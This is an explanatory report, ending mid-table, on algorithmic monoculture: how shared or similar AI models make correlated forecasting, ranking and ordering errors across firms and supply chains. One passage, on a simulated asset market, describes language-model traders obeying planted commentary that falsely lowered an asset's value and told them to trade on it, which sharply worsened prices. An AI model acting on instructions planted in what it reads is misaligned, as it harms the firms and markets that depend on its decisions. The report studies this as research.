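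A bigger problem is that each error is measured against the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing about events that happen half the time might each pick probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their forecasts would be unrelated, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. A high correlation on this measure is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike. Spiro contrasts his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from earlier research. A fair comparison would use people's errors on the same 568 questions.

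Two other results are better evidence of a shared mistake. First, all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If models also overestimated the chance of strikes or storms, firms might all order too much in advance. Second, the Metaculus community forecast the same events much more accurately, so better forecasts were possible. But its members could revise their forecasts as news came in, while the models saw only the question and its background.

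### Forecasts from past data

Time-series foundation models forecast directly from past figures. *Nexus* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models from four families (TimesFM, Chronos, TiRex and Moirai) on weather, electricity use, share prices and commodity prices. In every area, the average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers attribute this to the models all extending the same numerical history.

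These errors are all measured against the same actual outcomes, so surprises that nobody could have predicted raise the correlation. But Das and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to forecast from dated records of events. On weather and electricity, its errors had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.51 with those of the time-series models, even though the outcomes were the same.

Combining the two approaches reduced the average error for temperature to 1.97°C, from 2.66°C for the best time-series model, so the time-series models had all missed something predictable. For shares and commodities, the text helped much less and the errors stayed closely correlated, at 0.78 to 0.88.

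The researchers also forecast weekly sales, the test closest to what a shop would need to predict. The time-series models' errors were almost the same size, but the models may still have been wrong in different weeks. The paper does not report how strongly their errors were correlated.

Different models can make the same mistakes even when the data are easy to forecast. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on simple artificial series such as straight lines, waves and steady exponential growth. All three models pulled their forecasts towards the past average and reacted too little to exponential growth. They also made little use of a second series that revealed the future values of the first. Simple methods can solve most of these tasks, so difficulty does not explain the failures.

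The same weakness appeared in tests on real data from the Delaware River, where water levels at an upstream gauge help predict levels 100 miles downstream about 14 hours ahead. Adding the upstream readings reduced the error of DLinear, a small model with 840 parameters, by 24%, but reduced Chronos-2's error by only 6%. Chronos-2 was more accurate without the upstream readings, and the two models were almost equally accurate with them.

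A bottle maker might know its customers' production schedules two weeks in advance. If it and its competitors used models that neglected this information, they could all react late to the same rise in demand. Further training reduced individual faults in Chronos-2, but training on the whole set of tasks at once helped only a little.

The evidence for food and chemicals is even more limited. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, calculated what might happen if Moroccan cereal farms took fertiliser advice from several machine-learning models instead of one. These were conventional models, not foundation models.

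Belgaid had accuracy scores for each model but no measurements of how correlated their errors were, so he had to assume values for the correlation. When he assumed that the errors shared by each model's users were uncorrelated across models, using a mix of models reduced the calculated losses by 11% to 42%, depending on the crop. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction was 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 it was almost zero. The benefit of using a mix therefore depends heavily on this correlation, which nobody has measured for these farms.

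### What a hard week means for a supplier

If every model fails because a week was hard to predict, switching models would not have prevented the resulting shortage, though the shortage is as real as one caused by a shared fault.

In an invented example, many supermarket chains buy cold drinks from one bottler. Each chain's forecast error has two unrelated parts. Unexpected weather causes an error that is the same for every chain, with a standard deviation of 15 truckloads. The chain's model adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 truckloads. The total error has a variance of 15² + 10² = 325, so its standard deviation is about 18 truckloads.

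If all the chains share a model and make the same mistakes, their average error also has a standard deviation of 18. If every chain uses a different model and the models' mistakes are unrelated, those mistakes cancel out but the weather surprise remains, so the standard deviation falls only by about a sixth, to 15. The correlation between two chains' errors would still be 225/325, or 0.69. The bottler would need more stock or faster production to deal with the remaining error.

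However, a week that is hard for every model to forecast may still be predictable by other means. Das and colleagues' time-series models missed changes that written records helped to predict. A local planner might know about a festival that no model has data on. To find out whether a failure was avoidable, an investigator should therefore compare the leading models with forecasters that use different information or methods, not just with one another.

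### Overlooking the same suppliers

Models may also fail together when they recommend suppliers. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to leave out the same lesser-known brands, but made different recommendations from among the brands they did find. If this also holds for industrial suppliers, buyers using different models might spread their orders among well-known firms but all overlook a small producer that could have helped in a shortage.

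Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows how much a mixture of models could help with this kind of problem. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job. If all the firms had used one model, they would have chosen the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from 20, the figure was around 20%, so the mixture avoided most of these exclusions. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

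### What newer models might change

Many of these results come from old models. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and Jo and colleagues used data from the same leaderboards. Spiro used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are also from 2024. Fortuna and Bertalanič used open models with at most 72 billion parameters and turned off their extended reasoning. Chen included models from the first half of 2026 but tested them on mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, not sales or orders.

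Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, the remaining mistakes will be more alike. Joint failures could still become rarer. With a correlation of 0.5, the two imaginary grocers failed together on 5.5% of days. If better models halved each grocer's failure rate from 10% to 5% but raised the correlation to 0.8, both would fail on about 4% of days. Whether real models improve this way is unknown.

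The newest models are hard to test on forecasting because their training data may include the outcomes. Das and colleagues left out Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for this reason. A clean test would record several models' sales forecasts for a week before it begins, then compare them with what customers bought.

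## When sharing a model helps a group of firms and when it harms them

Firms that share a model share its strengths and its mistakes. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share components. If a shared model is more accurate than anything the firms could build themselves, each firm has good reason to use it, but the group may still end up making worse decisions than before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They showed that the harm can occur in ordinary conditions, whereas critics had mainly feared that a shared algorithm would fail everyone at once in unusual ones.

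The original argument is about two employers hiring from the same applicants. It works equally well for two food manufacturers looking for a supplier, if each supplier can serve only one of them.

### Two buyers and three suppliers

In this invented example, supplier A is worth 10 to either buyer, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0. The buyers don't know these values and rely on rankings that may be wrong. They choose in random order. The first buyer takes the top supplier in its ranking, and the second takes the highest remaining supplier in its own ranking.

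An inversion is a pair of suppliers ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the correct ranking has a weight of 1, and each inversion halves a ranking's weight. This is a version of the Mallows model, one of the two kinds of ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed. The weights add up to 2.625, and dividing each weight by this total gives the ranking's probability.

| Ranking | Inversions | Weight | Probability | Total value if both buyers use it |
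|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38.1% | 16 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% | 10 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% | 16 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 6 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% | 6 |

Two buyers who share one ranking take its top two suppliers, worth an average of 12.86 in total. If the buyers use separate rankings that are equally accurate but independent, the average total is 13.13.

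The first buyer does equally well with a shared or a fresh ranking. The second buyer does better with a fresh ranking, but only when the first has mistakenly taken B. A shared ranking with B at the top places A next 67% of the time, while a fresh ranking places A above C 76% of the time. This is because a ranking needs at least two inversions to place C above A, and a ranking with B at the top already has one of them.

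### Why both buyers would still share

Suppose the provider improves the shared ranking, so that each inversion multiplies the weight by 0.46 instead of 0.5. The ranking is now completely right 41% of the time, compared with 38% for a buyer's own. This table gives the average value that one buyer obtains, allowing for its equal chances of choosing first or second:

| This buyer uses | Other buyer uses its own ranking | Other buyer uses the shared ranking |
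|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.56 | 6.51 |
| The shared ranking | 6.74 | 6.54 |

Each buyer gains by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and get 6.54 each, or 13.08 together, when they could have had 13.13 together by keeping their own rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

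Their theorem is more general than the example. However accurate the buyers' own rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking will produce this trap if two conditions hold:

- when both rankings are equally accurate, the buyer that chooses second does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of the first buyer's;
- the buyer that chooses second does better when the first has used a less accurate ranking, because a better supplier is then more likely to be left.

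The proof begins with a shared ranking that is no more accurate than the buyers' own. By the first condition, a buyer whose rival uses the shared ranking would rather use its own. As the shared ranking improves, that buyer reaches a point where it does equally well with either ranking while its rival uses the shared one. By the second condition, it would do better using its own ranking against a rival that also used its own, less accurate ranking. Both buyers would therefore be better off if neither shared. A tiny further improvement makes each buyer strictly prefer the shared ranking, but still leaves both worse off than if neither shared.

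The group's loss from sharing may be small. In the example, both buyers adopt the shared ranking at the group's expense only if each inversion multiplies the weight by between about 0.452 and 0.468, and the group then loses less than 1%. Above that range, a buyer whose rival uses the shared ranking prefers its own, so the two don't both adopt it. Below it, the shared ranking is accurate enough that the group gains from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in a case with another kind of ranking error. With three firms and four applicants, the average value per firm fell only from 0.552 to 0.551.

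Sharing a model does not always harm firms. Under the Plackett–Luce model, each place in a ranking is a fresh draw from the suppliers that remain, so the second buyer does as well with a copy of the first buyer's ranking as with an independent one. In one case with 15 applicants, the second firm did better with the same ranking as its rival. Whether sharing hurts depends on the kinds of mistakes in the rankings, and nobody has measured these for models that choose suppliers.

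### How much a group can lose

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a reply by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), shows that if every firm picks its source of advice in its own interest, the firms together obtain at least half of the best possible total. (Jon Kleinberg, not Robert, co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The result holds for any number of firms and sources, assuming roughly that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

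This is because the suppliers in the best outcome fall into two groups. Some go to rivals that choose earlier, so the buyers as a whole still benefit from them. The rest would still be available to a buyer that switched to the source it uses in the best outcome. If no buyer wants to switch, the buyers already do at least as well on average as they would by switching. One of the two groups accounts for at least half of the best total, so the buyers obtain at least half.

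The limit applies only if no candidate has a negative value. A supplier of contaminated ingredients would have a negative value, because a buyer would be better off with no supplier. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that when some values are negative, the best total can be positive while the total under a shared ranking is negative.

With many firms, independent judgement can have a larger advantage. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market in which employers rate applicants and applicants prefer some employers to others. Similarly, if many buyers rated suppliers independently, a supplier would win business whenever at least one buyer rated it highly enough. Provided extreme rating errors are rare, a good supplier's highest rating would almost always beat a poor supplier's, so the buyers would choose almost only the best suppliers even though each buyer's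 ratings contained errors. If the buyers all used the same rating, they would all reject a supplier that was wrongly rated too low.

Applicants fare better under monoculture in one respect, because anyone the shared algorithm rates highly gets offers from every firm and can choose their favourite. A good supplier would likewise be more likely to get its preferred customer, although it might also be more likely to get none. If the number of contracts were fixed, the total number of suppliers without business would stay the same. Similarly, a shared model left 75% of applicants without an interview in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, but the same number of people could still have been hired.

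Both arguments for separate rankings rely on the rankings having independent errors. Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now questions this assumption. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people and algorithms both make correlated errors, which reduces the advantage of separate judgements. Errors by rival language models are strongly correlated, which supports this objection.

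They also simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Separate estimates led to better choices than one ordinary shared estimate, but a shared estimate that averaged all the separate ones did best. A shared model can therefore beat diverse models if it uses all of their information. To get this benefit, rival buyers would have to pool what they know about suppliers, and collecting so much overlapping information might not be worthwhile.

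Hedden and Raghavan think that perhaps the most convincing objection to monoculture is a lack of exploration. If a shared model keeps recommending established suppliers, a new one may never get a chance to prove itself. They point out that a developer could design a shared algorithm to try uncertain options, but a firm that needs a delivery tomorrow has little reason to risk an untested supplier.

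### Sharing a forecast along a chain

Competing buyers can lose by sharing a model, but a shop and its supplier may gain by sharing a forecast. Otherwise, the supplier sees only the shop's orders, which may swing much more than the shop's sales to customers.

In *Model retraining and information sharing in a supply chain* (2021), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari simulated a chain of five firms. Average customer demand jumped to a new level every 50 to 100 periods. Each firm forecast demand from the orders it received and ordered enough to reach a target stock. When a firm updated its forecast, its orders changed, and its supplier could mistake this for a change in customer demand. Frequent updates caused firms nearer the factory to hold larger stocks. When all five firms used the retailer's forecasting model instead, they held equal amounts of stock and the chain lost fewer sales.

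In the milk example, when sales rose from 100 to 110 crates, the shop ordered 140, and the dairy used that order as its forecast and ordered bottles for 260 crates. If it had used the shop's forecast of 110, it would have ordered bottles for 170 crates. The next day it would have ordered bottles for 40 crates instead of none.

The retailer's information about customers is what helped the chain. A dairy that bought the same foundation model as the shop would get this information only if the shop also shared its sales or forecasts, which it could do even if the dairy used a different model. The simulation is therefore evidence for sharing information along a chain, but it provides little evidence about whether every firm should use the same foundation model.

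A supplier that adopts its customer's forecast also adopts its mistakes. Suppose the shop's model misreads a storm warning and raises the forecast to 110, while sales stay at 100. The shop orders 130 crates. The dairy's response depends on its forecast:

| Dairy's forecast | Crates' worth of bottles it orders |
|---|---|
| 130, copied from the shop's order | 220 |
| 110, copied from the shop's forecast | 160 |
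| 100, from its own correct reading of the warning | 130 |

Sharing the forecast is better than reacting to the order alone, but an accurate second opinion is better still.

Now suppose fifty rival shops use the model that misread the warning. Each enters its own sales figures, so the dairy learns nothing more about customers from the shops' use of the same model, but it receives their extra orders of 30 crates each at the same time. A widely used foundation model could link firms in both ways, serving the fifty shops as well as the dairy and its bottle maker. Ezaki and colleagues simulated a chain with only one retailer and no lead times, so they could not test whether the benefit along the chain would outweigh the harm from rivals' shared errors.

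### A thousand containers and two ports

Firms can also harm each other by acting on the same correct information. In an invented example, a strike closes a harbour and hauliers have to divert 1,000 containers. Port A delays all its cargo by two days, plus one day for every 100 containers above 600. Port B always delays cargo by three days.

| Containers sent to A | Containers sent to B | Delay at A (days) | Delay at B (days) | Average delay (days) |
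|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 | – | 6 |
| 700 | 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 600 | 400 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 3 | 3 |

Port A is the right choice for a single container while the port is quiet. Testing one agent would not reveal a problem with this advice, but if every agent follows it, the delay triples to six days.

With a 700/300 split, no haulier can save time by switching ports. A 600/400 split would cut the average delay to 2.4 days, but hauliers at B would then want to move to A. Agents that perfectly anticipated each other's choices but pursued their own firms' interests would therefore end up with a three-day delay, which is no better than sending everything to B. Keeping the 600/400 split would require a booking limit at A, a fee or some other coordination.

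The harm also depends on how many firms follow the same advice. If users of one model send 700 containers or fewer to A, other hauliers can keep the delay at three days by choosing B. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) contains a similar result for two routes that both slow down as traffic grows. Players who follow the crowd don't reduce efficiency as long as more than half of players choose rationally.

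### Would identical agents choose the same port?

An agent that expects its rivals to choose A might choose B. But if all the agents reason this way, they will all choose B. To spread out, they need something that differs between them, such as where their cargo is going, or a random choice. If each of 1,000 containers independently had a 70% chance of going to A, about 700 would go there, typically give or take 15. If ten hauliers each made one random choice for 100 containers, with the same 70% chance, the number would typically vary by about 145, enough to add a day or more to the delay.

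In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can avoid making the same choice. They asked 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour, and promised a reward only if another player's answer was different. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 8% for pairs of different models and 4% for pairs of people.

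The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but copies could still choose the same obscure answer. Telling a model that it was playing against its own copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points. Asking it to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random worked better, and copies then agreed 12% of the time. But two firms choosing between two ports would still pick the same one half the time, even if each tossed a fair coin.

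Agents can adjust when they face the same choice repeatedly. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) describes a simulation in which 40 language-model agents chose between two routes to work. On the first day, they all took the route that is faster when empty, and the trip took more than twice as long as it did later. After six days, they had split 15 to 25, and both routes took equally long.

People can also learn to coordinate through practice. In experiments summarised in *The Coordination Gap* (2026), the number of people entering a market settled near its capacity, although their individual choices remained hard to predict. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language-model agents coordinated no better than people or simple programs when they competed for a limited resource. After a sudden port closure, hauliers may have no chance to practise.

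### Fifty shippers and twenty hauliers

Ezaki's group has since run the only known test of rival firms that share both a model and a set of suppliers. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put language models in charge of 50 simulated shippers. Each day, every shipper had one load to move and ranked three of 20 hauliers. The load went to the highest-ranked of the three with enough capacity left. Hauliers that had to turn away a lot of work raised their prices.

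With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers put the same haulier first on the first day, depending on the run. When the set of hauliers was the same, shippers using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also put that haulier first most often.

Full lorries and higher prices then spread the loads across more hauliers. Over the month, the share of first choices that went to the top three hauliers fell from 79% to 42%, compared with 18% when shippers chose at random. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale, and shippers' surplus, the value of a delivery minus its price, halved. Capacity limits caused most of the spreading, and prices affected how fast it happened. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the haulier that was most popular at first lost its lead more slowly but ended with a similar share.

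New hauliers also got a chance to prove themselves, because the favourites were fully booked. One haulier that began with a misleadingly poor rating carried 81 loads in a month and ended with a rating close to its true quality. Hedden and Raghavan's worry about exploration may therefore matter less where capacity is tight.

The most effective remedy was to show shippers how much capacity each haulier had left that day. The top three's final share was then 29%, and the shippers' surplus was about double what it was without this information. In the port case, a live count of bookings could have a similar effect. Once agents had booked 700 containers at A, the next agent would see that both ports took three days.

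Mixing models from the three providers had no clear effect. The top three hauliers' share ended at 41%, compared with 46% in the comparison runs, and five runs were too few to tell whether this difference was due to chance. The choice of model did matter. When shippers could see all 20 hauliers, the top three's share reached 51% with Gemini but stayed at or below 31% with Claude. Firms that share a model could therefore have more or less congestion if they all switched to another.

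The shippers' instructions differed only in a stated priority, such as cost or reliability. Real firms have different contracts, software and data, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day crowding as a worst case. The hauliers set prices by a fixed formula and never tried to exploit the models' preferences. Each shipper had one load a day regardless of what happened, so the simulation can't show whether agents would have ordered too much or hoarded stock.

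### When everyone acts on the same signal

Ross and colleagues tested language models in a setting where nobody runs out of capacity. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then compared the parts of the trades that the price gaps did not explain.

Pairs of more capable models had more closely correlated remainders, whether capability was measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning or by users' ratings. Having the same provider made no clear difference. Averaging across more models could reduce the variance of the remainder from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010, because correlated errors do not fully cancel out.

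These remainders are not all mistakes. A trader may have good reasons to respond to a trend or an analyst's view, and two capable models may respond alike because both are right. The result also comes from only 21 pairs of models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could strongly influence the result.

The researchers then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. At first, a market maker quoted prices and all the other traders bought and sold at random. With each of the three language models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as copies of that model replaced the random traders. The agents' identical responses helped when the signal about the asset's value was sound.

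The most capable of the three models produced the least accurate prices. With only language models trading, the average error was 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Sonnet responded more cautiously to price gaps, so the market took longer to correct them. Someone ranking the models by general ability would not have predicted this order.

The benefit reversed when every agent received commentary falsely stating that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The price error then grew as language models replaced random traders, until it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with harmless commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

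The commentary also instructed the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment measured both how willing they were to follow planted instructions and how prone they were to make the same misjudgement. Agents that place supply orders could have either problem if they read the same manipulated market report.

Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times in the first market experiment and three times in the one with commentary. They used small or mid-sized models. The traders in each market were all copies of the same model, so the experiments don't show how a market with several models would have behaved.

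The benefits of agreement may also be smaller in a supply chain. In the simulated market, traders who all spotted a low price could correct it together, because the market maker quoted prices to everyone. But a dairy has a limited number of crates of milk, so if fifty shops correctly predict a heatwave and order at once, some may get none.

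## What language models do when they place the orders

A shop or an importer can order too much or too little, unlike Ezaki and colleagues' shippers, who couldn't choose how much to ship. Several research groups have let language models choose order quantities, mostly in the beer game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s.

### The beer game

Four players each run one firm in a chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, the first three order from the next firm up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. Each firm pays for the stock it holds and pays more, typically twice as much per crate, for orders it can't fill. In the standard version, customers buy four crates a week for four weeks and eight a week after that.

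Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, watched players turn this single change in demand into large swings in orders. They had counted only about a third of their supply line, meaning the stock they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a wholesaler is ten crates short and deliveries take four weeks. It orders ten extra crates, sees no improvement the next week, and orders ten more. By the time the first ten arrive, it has ordered 40. An order-up-to policy avoids this mistake because it counts all stock on order.

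Not knowing what customers will buy gives players some reason to overreact, so Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player that customers were equally likely to buy any number of crates from 0 to 8. They also ruled out price changes, batch ordering and rationing, but the bullwhip effect still appeared.

People make this mistake to different degrees and at different times, but fifty firms that let the same model place their orders might all make it to the same degree after the same piece of news.

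### A typhoon that may not arrive

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested how agents respond to such news. In their version of the game, goods travelled from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then a wholesaler and a retailer. Customer demand averaged four units a day and followed the same probability distribution as in Croson and Donohue's experiment.

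On day 11, all four firms received a warning of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days. On day 15, an update either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. These percentages were the true odds. The port authority announced its decision on day 16, and any closure began the next day. Orders took four days to arrive, so only the importer's orders from days 11 and 12 could pass through the port before a closure.

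The researchers built four chains, each run by a different model: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Within a chain, each firm was a separate agent that couldn't see the others' stock, and each was told to minimise the whole chain's cost. Every chain faced the same ten sequences of customer demand, with and without warnings.

For comparison, the researchers also ran a chain on an order-up-to policy. While a warning was in force, the importer in this chain raised its target by the shortage it could expect:

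extra stock = chance of closure × days closed × daily demand

This comes to 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units at first and 8.4 units if the chance rises to 70%. The other firms added nothing because they don't receive goods through the port.

The second and third columns of this table cover days 11 to 15 when the update raised the chance of closure. The cost columns are in the game's own units.

| Chain run by | Extra orders, whole chain (benchmark = 1) | Extra units the importer ordered | Cost in normal weather | Change in average cost due to warnings | Demand sequences on which warnings raised cost |
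|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | 15.5 | 852 | +61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | 10.6 | 1,051 | +169.4 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | 9.2 | 686 | +26.3 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | 4.0 | 618 | +17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| Benchmark rule | 1 | 8.0 | 593 | −2.0 | – |

Three of the four models ordered 1.8 to 3.3 times as much extra stock as the benchmark, and they ordered more extra stock than it did on all ten demand sequences. The warnings raised average cost in every model's chain, though the increase was statistically significant only for Opus and Sonnet. In those two chains, the warnings added more cost than the typhoon would be expected to add in a chain that followed the order-up-to policy and received no warnings.

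Preparing could help only a little. The best simple rule, which added only half the expected shortage, saved 7.8 on these ten sequences and 6.3 over 1,000 sequences. But on average, the models' supply chains did worse with warnings than without them, even when the port closed.

One reason is that retailers and wholesalers stocked up as well. On day 11, a retailer run by Sonnet wrote that a possible closure "argues for ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4". When the researchers made every firm in the benchmark chain do this, the warnings never reduced costs, however small the extra orders, even though the approach sounds prudent for a single shop. The firms nearest the customer drew stock away from the importer just before its supply stopped.

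Sonnet lost the most even though Opus ordered more, because much of what Sonnet ordered came too late. Sonnet placed only 27% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, compared with 38% to 51% for the other models. Its importer then ordered more while the port was shut. Sonnet's agents counted at most 27% of their supply line, even less than Sterman's players did, while the other models counted between 47% and 90%.

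The agents coped better with ordinary demand. Orders in all four chains varied less than customers' purchases did, so there was no bullwhip effect. By contrast, a formula based on Sterman's players made the variance of the factory's orders 3.8 times that of customer demand. The models held more stock than they needed, which made the Sonnet chain 77% more expensive than the benchmark and the Terra chain 4%. A firm that tested these agents only under ordinary demand could miss how they react to alarming news.

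Ten demand sequences are enough to establish the large losses but not the small ones. The researchers used one wording of the instructions and set the models to low reasoning effort, so other wording or more reasoning might produce better decisions. The factory had unlimited capacity, and each chain had a single importer, so firms did not compete for supplies.

### An illustration: ten importers and one warning

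Joo and colleagues measured what one importer orders. Suppose, as they did not test, that ten importers bring goods through the same port and all receive the same warning. Each normally orders four units a day, so together they order 200 units over five days. This table multiplies the measured extra orders by ten:

| Who places the ten importers' orders | Extra units if the forecast worsens | Extra units if the forecast eases |
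|---|---|---|
| All Opus 5.5 | 155 | 118 |
| All Sonnet 5.5 | 106 | 90 |
| All GPT-6.2 Sol | 92 | 86 |
| All GPT-6.1 Terra | 40 | 35 |
| Even mix of the four models | 98 | 82 |
| Benchmark rule | 80 | 41 |

If the forecast worsens, ten importers that all use Opus order 78% more than normal from the supplier, while an even mix of the four models orders 49% more. Mixing the models shrinks the surge by more than a third but does not remove it, because all four order more when the forecast worsens.

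An even mix of models always produces the average of the surges its members would produce alone. It protects the supplier if the importers would otherwise all have chosen Opus, but it makes the surge about two and a half times as large as if they had all chosen Terra. Knowing which model responds best to warnings would therefore help more than diversity alone, at least for this kind of event.

Much of the surge is a reasonable response to the risk, since the benchmark rule also orders 80 extra units. But half that buffer worked better in the simulations, so the ideal surge may be closer to 40 units. If the forecast eases, the benchmark rule orders less than usual on the day of the update, while most of the models still order more. The mix then orders twice as much extra stock as the benchmark.

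The table assumes that each of the ten importers would behave like the average importer in the experiment. The importers in the experiment were also passing on extra orders from wholesalers that used the same model. The figures would change if the wholesalers used a different model, or if the supplier ran short and the importers reacted to one another.

### Models that err in opposite directions

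Mixing models helps more when some order too much and others too little. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, found an example with older models in a task where a single firm restocked a product with uncertain demand and delivery times.

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Periods in which the firm ran out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% |
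| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% |

Qwen held nearly three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 and ran out just as often. DeepSeek held little stock and ran out in more than half of the periods. A supplier serving users of both Qwen and DeepSeek could expect some of the two models' errors to offset each other. In the same study's beer game, however, all five models tested overestimated demand and produced a bullwhip effect, so two models can err in opposite directions on one task and in the same direction on another.

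In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when firms in one supply chain use models of different strength. They paired DeepSeek-V3 with the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1 with the stronger GPT-5. They ran 32 games of 20 rounds for each arrangement, and each agent tried to minimise its own firm's costs.

Order swings grew along the chain in every arrangement. Costs were lower when all four firms used the stronger model than when all four used the weaker one (487 compared with 751 for DeepSeek, and 567 compared with 642 for GPT). But when only the wholesaler, distributor or factory used the stronger model, that firm's costs fell while the chain's total cost rose above that of a chain using only the weaker model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the stronger agent reacted more strongly to orders that other firms had already distorted.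 When every agent could see the stock and unfilled orders of all four firms, the swings shrank in every arrangement.

The experiment shows that an upgrade at one firm can harm its trading partners. It doesn't show whether a market is steadier when competitors buy models from different providers, because the mixed chains never combined DeepSeek with GPT and contained no competing firms.

Jiang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek chains had significantly smaller order swings than GPT chains in nine of twelve comparisons, but there was no significant difference between chains made up entirely of R1 and chains made up entirely of GPT-5. The researchers conclude that the strongest models converge on a nearly optimal strategy, but their evidence does not fully support this. Both sets of chains still amplified orders, and swings of similar size need not happen at the same time. The newer models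 in the typhoon experiment had not converged either, since Opus's importer ordered almost four times as many extra units as Terra's.

### Alerts and stockpiling

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated US medicine shortages, with language models acting as the manufacturers, the regulator and a single buyer for all hospitals. It found drawbacks to both early warnings and silence, which matters if authorities consider issuing fewer warnings to keep agents from over-ordering.

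When the regulator warned of possible shortages instead of waiting until they were confirmed, the buyer's average stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply barely changed. Stockpiling made sense for the buyer because running out would have cost it more than holding spare stock. Manufacturers were unsure whether the demand would last and did not invest in extra capacity.

In a separate test, the researchers switched off the regulator's announcements. Simulated shortages then lasted 19.1% longer than the real ones they were modelled on, compared with 4.5% longer when the announcements were on. The buyer stockpiled anyway once deliveries fell short, and manufacturers were slower to expand without a public signal they could trust. The simulation had only one buyer, so it can't show whether rival hospitals would have competed for the same stock.

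*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2026) reports hoarding in one of its simulated supply chains, but the simulation's code caused it, not a model's choice. A manufacturer ordered stock on behalf of a retailer and then kept all of it, because the program that moved the stock had no step for sending it on to the retailer. The retailer often met less than 5% of customer demand, compared with about 11% under a fixed ordering rule. In other parts of the study, ordinary code replaced some of the AI's answers.

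This is weak evidence about how language models behave, but a good example of a fault in the software around them. If a planning software vendor shipped such a fault, its customers could make the same mistake even if they used different models.

### The same model can order differently

A shared model doesn't always produce the same orders, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Amar (2026) found in *MANGO Arena* that this randomness can matter a great deal in a supply chain. Three small models ran chains in which a retailer bought from a distributor, the distributor from a factory, and the factory from a supplier. In some games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

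Amar played the fire games twice with GPT-6 Luna, using the same instructions and the same customer demand. This table gives the variance of each firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand:

| Demand sequence | Retailer, first run | Retailer, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
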